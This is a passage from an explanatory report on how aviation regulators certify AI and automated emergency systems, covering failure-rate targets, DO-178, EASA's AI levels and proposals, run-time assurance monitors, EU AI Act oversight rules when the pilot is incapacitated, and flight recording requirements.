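For those decisions, an adviser should not treat a crew member's agreement as evidence that they are fit to give it. It could ask a question that takes some thought, such as the aircraft's height or the name of the nearest airport, and call a colleague or a controller if the answer is wrong or slow. In a spacecraft, the second opinion might have to come from Earth, so the delay could determine who approves a treatment. If the patient can safely wait 40 minutes for a reply, a doctor on Earth should approve the drug. If not, a crewmate must decide with the assistant's help. The mission's doctors should decide before launch which treatments that crewmate may give.

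## What regulators require before AI may advise or take control

Before a machine enters service, regulators have to settle what it may do, because the crew may be unable to correct it later. Aviation has the most developed method for this, which works well for software that people wrote line by line but badly for software that learned from examples.

### From hazard to permitted failure rate

Approval of an airliner system starts with a list of the ways it could fail and the harm each failure would do. The US guidance, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), sets a maximum failure rate for each degree of harm.

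| Class | Typical effect | Highest rate per flight hour, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, a little more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller margins, or a significant increase in the crew's work | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

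The last figure is derived from accident records. *AMJ 25.1309*, older European guidance, starts from about one serious accident per million flight hours. If aircraft systems cause a tenth of these, together they cause one accident per ten million hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness then assumes that a large aircraft has 100 failures that could kill people, so each may occur about once per billion hours. The 100 is a round number, not a count from a particular aircraft.

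Engineers must show that catastrophic failures would be rare. They must also assume that any single part can fail on any flight, however unlikely, and show that the result would not be catastrophic. Boeing rated a mistaken MCAS activation as only "major", so this rule did not stop it from relying on one angle-of-attack vane.

An emergency system is almost always idle, so it can break without anyone noticing. For hidden faults that could contribute to the most serious failures, the FAA accepts a design in which the failure rate multiplied by the time between checks is no more than 1 in 1,000. A system that breaks once in 100,000 hours would therefore need a check at least every 100 hours.

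Manufacturers may count on the crew to deal with a fault if the crew will recognise the warning and can reasonably be expected to act in time. The FAA's 2024 revision gives more weight to documenting pilots' response times, as Congress instructed in a 2020 law passed after the 737 MAX crashes. If a system works only when the crew is unconscious, its manufacturer cannot count on the crew, so the system must handle its own faults.

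### Tracing code to requirements

Failure rates suit parts that wear out. Software does not wear out, and its faults are mistakes that people made while specifying or writing it. Engineers once found such mistakes by testing everything a system could do, but the FAA's guidance accepts that this is impossible or impractical for complex systems. Manufacturers instead follow a disciplined process, which for software is the industry standard DO-178:

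1. The worst harm the software could do determines its level, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect). Higher levels require more checks.
2. Engineers write down what the software must do and break this down until a programmer can implement each requirement.
3. Programmers link each piece of code to a requirement. They must remove or justify any code that serves none.
4. Testers derive their tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code the tests exercise. At level A, they must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

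None of this produces a failure rate. It gives the regulator reason to believe that few mistakes remain.

The process breaks down for a learned component, such as a camera that detects unconscious pilots. Engineers cannot divide "detect an unconscious pilot" into requirements for individual pixels. Training sets millions of numerical weights in the software, and nobody can link any one of them to a requirement. Programmers can trace the code that applies the weights, but it is short and has few branches, so a handful of pictures might exercise every line without showing whether the camera can recognise a stroke.

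EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the page of a European standards group working on the problem, is a little misleading when it describes AI as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", because a network with fixed weights normally gives the same output for the same input. The difficulty is that nobody can predict its output for a new face without running it.

### Three billion hours

The obvious alternative is to test the component until its record proves it safe. Suppose that failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is no higher than λ, testers need a failure-free run long enough to bring this chance down to 5 per cent:

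T = ln(20) / λ ≈ 3 / λ.

| Rate to demonstrate | Failure-free hours needed | Time with 1,000 aircraft flying non-stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (major) | 300,000 | 12.5 days |
| 1 in 10 million (hazardous) | 30 million | 3.4 years |
| 1 in a billion (catastrophic) | 3 billion | 342 years |

A single failure during the test would raise the last requirement from 3 billion to 4.7 billion hours. In principle, any change to the software restarts the count. The calculation also assumes that the test flights resemble later service, which is hardest to ensure for rare events. Simulators can add hours, but only in situations their designers thought to include.

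It helps to consider an emergency system's decision to take over separately from the flying that follows. If the pilot of a single-pilot aircraft collapses once in a million hours, the upper estimate for the oldest airline pilots, and the automatic landing fails once in 1,000 attempts, a collapse ends in a crash once in a billion hours. About 3,000 successful landings in a row would show with 95 per cent confidence that the system fails no more than once in 1,000 attempts. A manufacturer could stage that many, but the tests would not reproduce the slumped body or other problems that may accompany a real collapse.

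The trigger could go wrong in any hour of any flight. If a fit crew cannot cancel a false activation, the failure may be catastrophic, and showing by testing alone that it is rare enough would take 3 billion hours. But if the crew can cancel it easily, the failure may count only as "major", which reduces the testing to 300,000 hours. A manufacturer could collect those hours on ordinary flights, with the software running but disconnected from the controls. A good override therefore protects a healthy crew and can also make it practical to test a learned trigger. This depends on crews noticing and cancelling false activations, which Boeing wrongly assumed they would do with MCAS.

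### EASA's levels of AI

EASA classifies AI by how much a person hands over to it, then sets the evidence it requires according to how much harm a failure could do. EASA (2026), a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, gives four main levels. The finer division below follows Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, and mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blogger's guide to EASA's latest draft. The level given for each example is a suggestion and assumes that the system uses machine learning.

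| Level | Who does what | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Software analyses information in the background, with no link to a decision. | A program that sorts sensor data |
| 1A | Software informs a person. | A camera that warns a drowsy pilot |
| 1B | Software helps a person choose. | The astronauts' medical assistant |
| 2A | Software acts towards the person's goal, and the person can override it. | A learned autopilot with an alert pilot watching |
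| 2B | Person and software share a goal and divide the work. | Air-Guardian |
| 3A | Software has full authority, and a distant person can step in when alerted. | A landing with an unconscious pilot and a ground operator who can intervene |
| 3B | Software has full authority and no person is involved. | The same landing with no such operator |

A learned version of Autoland would not fit a single level. It would be at level 2A with two conscious pilots watching, as in Colorado. If both then fainted, it would move to level 3 without any change in the software. A regulator should classify such a system by the worst case it is supposed to handle, because it is installed for that case.

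The sources give different dates for these levels. Weitering (2024), in *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*, reports that EASA anticipated pilot assistance and human-AI teaming this decade, and fully autonomous airliners around 2050. Andrew Mitchell of the flight school FTE Jerez told Halldale that EASA did not expect to approve anything at level 2 or 3A before 2035. Both accounts put level 3B at about 2050. EASA's roadmap dates from May 2023, and since then AI has advanced much faster than the methods for approving it.

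### What EASA has proposed

On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA presents it as the aviation sector's response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA and others on its main demands:

- The organisation must define the conditions in which the system will work, called its operational domain, and show that the training and test data represent them.
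- It must keep the data sets independent of each other and record where the data came from.
- It must assess the risks, including hazards specific to AI, before it applies for approval.
- Users must get enough explanation to understand the system's limits and intervene safely.
- The organisation must monitor performance in service, detect deviations and keep traceable records.
- The system may not go on learning in service. Engineers retrain it on the ground and introduce each new version through a documented process.

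The operational domain, meaning the conditions that a system's makers have declared and tested, partly replaces the missing link between code and requirements. Inspectors can check whether the system was working in those conditions, even though they cannot trace an output to a requirement. For a system that detects incapacitation, the makers would need to state which illnesses, ages, faces, sunglasses and lighting their test data covered. Few real collapses in flight have been recorded, so an accurate list would include few conditions.

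120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a drone website's summary, reports that the proposal covers only levels 1 and 2 and excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic. An advisory system could therefore gain approval under the proposal. A learned system that lands an airliner with an unconscious crew would fall outside it, both because of its level and because its failure could be catastrophic. Garmin's Autoland and the F-16's Auto GCAS also fall outside it, because engineers wrote their rules by hand and the ordinary method applies.

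Comments on the proposal closed on 10 February 2026. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to connect the general rules to each part of aviation, according to *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*. In September, EASA still called the first a proposal and did not list the second among its recent work. Meanwhile, it can approve learned systems case by case. For example, EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning Based Systems* (2022) is a special condition, which is a set of extra requirements for novel technology. EASA issued it because its specifications for small aircraft did not adequately cover matters such as explainability.

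For Level 3, there is only a draft concept paper, which has no legal force. EASA (2026) released it in June and took comments until 12 August. It covers operations in which the human user is remote or absent. According to mefby, it also proposes credit for "net safety benefit". If an AI system clearly makes flying safer overall, EASA could lower the required rigour by one level, though never for catastrophic failures.

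Garmin used a similar argument to get a lower standard for Autoland. That argument does not justify a lower standard for a trigger that is active on every flight, so EASA would do well to assess the trigger separately from the flying that follows.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects to the direction of these rules. It told Halldale that humans must remain "the sole decision-making authority", and warned against giving AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. It also wants AI to meet the same standards as any other aircraft system, and rejects "black boxes" whose decisions nobody can follow. The demand for equal standards is reasonable, but keeping sole authority with humans does not help passengers whose only pilot has collapsed.

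### The FAA and the joint standard

The American regulator, the FAA, has moved more slowly. It published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in July 2024, more than four years after EASA's first roadmap. The 31-page document sets out seven principles, favours small steps and treats AI as a tool rather than a human. The Air Current found no real surprises in it, and Weitering notes that it gives no dates. According to Urban Air Mobility News, the FAA also planned to issue a policy statement towards the end of 2024, telling applicants to disclose any use of AI early and agree on a path to approval.

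Version I still appears to be the only version of the roadmap. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), which covers research from 2021 to 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence. An American manufacturer with a learned emergency system would have to negotiate the system's requirements individually with the FAA.

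Both regulators expect to rely on an industry standard that is still being written. The American body SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019 to write it. The standard, called ARP6983 / ED-324, will cover the development and assurance of aircraft systems that use machine learning. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for an FAA meeting, gave a target of June 2026. By late October the standard was still a draft, and EUROCAE gave 31 December 2026 as the target. The supporting material, worked examples and a study of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) were due in June 2027.

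The delay matters because the proposed rules set objectives for manufacturers, and the standard should define what work counts as meeting them. Until the standard is published, two manufacturers could test the same kind of pilot monitor in quite different ways and each reasonably believe its evidence was enough.

### A simple monitor over a complex controller

In run-time assurance, engineers verify a simpler system around the learned component that prevents its mistakes from becoming dangerous, so they don't have to prove that the component is always right. This approach, also known as the Simplex architecture, has a precedent in the Boeing 777, which according to *Certified Control* (2021) runs a complex flight controller and a second one, based on the older 747, to keep the aircraft within limits that engineers already understood. Auto GCAS applies the same idea with a human pilot in place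 of the learned component.

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish between being within the limits now and being able to stay there. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything, but it is no longer safe. The monitor must therefore act while the backup can still succeed. In each cycle, several times a second, it works like this:

1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor reads the state of the aircraft, such as its height and speed.
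3. It predicts where the aircraft would be if it carried out this command and the backup then took over.
4. If the backup could still keep the aircraft within its limits, the command goes through unchanged.
5. If not, the backup takes control now.

Suppose that a learned controller is bringing an airliner down to breathable air after a loss of cabin pressure, and must not descend below 3,000 metres. The backup simply levels off. The lowest height at which it can take over is

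h = h₀ + v × t + v² / (2a),

where h₀ is the floor, v the rate of descent, t the delay before the aircraft responds, and a the upward acceleration that the backup can produce. At 30 metres per second, with a one-second delay and a gentle 2.5 metres per second squared, the aircraft loses 30 metres before it responds and 180 while levelling off. The monitor must switch at 3,210 metres. At half that rate of descent, it can wait until 3,060.

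The engineers need to verify only this formula, the backup and the switch between them. Hobbs and colleagues note that this work does not grow when the main controller becomes more complex, and engineers need not repeat it when they update that controller. If the controller reached the limit once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor and backup failed once in a million such cases, the aircraft would break the limit once in a billion hours. Engineers could demonstrate the controller's rate with about 3,000 hours of testing, instead of the 3 billion needed to demonstrate the aircraft's rate directly.

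### Where the monitor fails

That multiplication assumes that the controller and the monitor fail independently. If both use the same altimeter and it reads 150 metres too high, the monitor will switch when the aircraft is actually at 3,060 metres, and the aircraft will level off at 2,850, even though both parts worked as designed. If a shared sensor caused one in a hundred of the controller's approaches to the limit, the aircraft would break the limit about once in 100,000 hours, ten thousand times too often.

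A separate sensor helps, preferably one that works on a different principle, such as a satellite receiver alongside a pressure altimeter. Software needs similar variety. *GURU* (2026) cites experience from nuclear plants, where the main concern about common-cause failure in digital controls is a software fault present in every identical copy. Running the same monitor on three computers protects against a broken computer, but not against a programming error, because all three will share it.

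The guarantee also holds only if the aircraft behaves as the formula predicts. If ice or damage halved the backup's upward acceleration, levelling off would take 360 metres instead of 180, and the aircraft would sink 180 metres below the floor. Engineers can allow for this with a larger margin, but the monitor will then interrupt more safe manoeuvres.

A minimum altitude of 3,000 metres is too low over the Rocky Mountains, where many peaks are higher, and no check of the code would reveal this.

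Hobbs and colleagues use a mathematical definition in which a state is safe if the controller can keep the system within its limits forever. No aeroplane can do this in the air, because it eventually runs out of fuel. So unless a pilot will soon wake up, the backup must also be able to land the aircraft, which makes it about as complicated as Autoland.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design in which the backup controller need not be verified in advance. A monitor checks the backup's plan in every cycle and keeps the last plan that passed, so one is always available. In simulated groups of F-16s, this prevented collisions even though the neural networks flying the aircraft sometimes issued unsafe commands. The safety proof still depends on an accurate model of how the aircraft moves.

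In emergency systems, a monitor of this kind leaves a more basic gap because it checks what the controller does with the aircraft, but not whether it should have control. If a learned detector mistakes a resting pilot for an unconscious one, the takeover is a mistake even if every command that follows is within limits. The detector therefore needs evidence of its own. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) likewise treats run-time assurance as an addition to testing and verification, which cannot anticipate everything a system will meet.

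### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, the provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies;
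- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system;
- intervene, or stop the system so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

Article 14 of the Act applies to aircraft, cars and trains only indirectly, through their own safety laws. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation, and neighbouring articles do the same for the laws on motor vehicles and railways. When the European Commission writes detailed rules under those laws for AI used as a safety component, it must take into account the Act's high-risk requirements, including Article 14. EASA's proposal begins that work for aviation. Until such rules exist for cars, a carmaker whose driver monitor uses machine learning must meet the vehicle regulations but has no separate duty under Article 14.

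The Act also defines AI as software that infers how to produce its outputs, which excludes programs that only follow rules people wrote. A locomotive's vigilance timer and Autoland are therefore not AI under the Act. This definition makes sense for a law about AI, but passengers need protection from a bad takeover by either kind of software.

### When the overseer is unconscious

Article 14 is written for a conscious overseer. An incapacitated pilot cannot do any of the things it lists, so applying the article literally would rule out an emergency system in the situation the system is designed for. The duty to provide a way of stopping the system also means something different in flight, because switching off the only thing flying the aircraft would cause a crash.

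According to mefby, EASA's draft concept paper tries to solve this with two kinds of oversight. In remote oversight, a person elsewhere steps in when the system raises an alert. In delegated oversight, an independent technical system does the monitoring in place of a person.

A person can oversee an aircraft remotely only if they have accurate information, enough time and some means of acting on the aircraft. The Denver controller had at best the first two. Full control from the ground would be open to attack, so a more limited power would be safer. For example, a ground operator could reject one airport, and the software would then choose again from its own list.

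Delegated oversight, in which a second machine supervises the first, amounts to run-time assurance. It can be valuable, but it does not meet Article 14's requirement for oversight by "natural persons". The people involved set the second machine's limits months or years earlier. Someone who decided in advance how steeply the aircraft may descend cannot notice during the flight that the runway is flooded. Regulators should accept delegated oversight where a delay or a lost link would make a remote person useless, but they should describe it as a technical safeguard, not as human oversight.

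A fit pilot can also exercise some authority before the emergency, by confirming during flight preparation that the system works, seeing which airports it would consider and excluding any that are closed. EASA remarks that simply placing a human in the loop is not enough. A brief check by a fit pilot before take-off may be more useful than much longer nominal supervision by a dazed one.

### Records and reports

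When nobody aboard could watch, the recording may be the only account of what happened. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and EASA's proposed rules extend this requirement to aviation. An ordinary flight data recorder stores control movements and instrument readings. For a learned component, investigators also need the software version, its input and output, the monitor's decisions, and each prompt and response.

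EASA's ban on learning in service helps investigators. Because the network does not change between versions, they can feed it the recorded data again and should get the same output. They can then alter one thing at a time, for example by removing the pilot's sunglasses from the image, to find what caused the error. This works only if the recorder kept the images and not just the conclusion "pilot unresponsive". Pilots may resist such recordings unless the law protects them. The European Cockpit Association wants data from pilots to be used only with their collective consent, and not for punitive or commercial purposes.

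A recording is of little use if nobody has to report the event. American operators must notify the NTSB immediately if illness or injury prevents a required crew member from performing normal duties. The two pilots over Colorado were well, so that clause did not cover the first automatic landing of its kind. European law gives pilots and others in aviation 72 hours to report events that pose a significant risk to safety. Cases such as a takeover that the pilot cancels after five seconds are the best evidence of how often a system is wrong, but they might seem too trivial to report.

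Cars leave even less evidence. New cars in the EU must carry an event data recorder, but it saves only a few seconds of data around a crash. If a car stops gently on the hard shoulder because its system wrongly detected that the driver was incapacitated, the recorder saves nothing. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers cars that keep their lane without the driver's attention, requires a log of when each activation, request for the driver to take over and emergency manoeuvre occurred. The same kind of log for emergency stops, with a short report from whoever reached the car, would provide the count of activations that delegates lacked when they debated Regulation No. 79.
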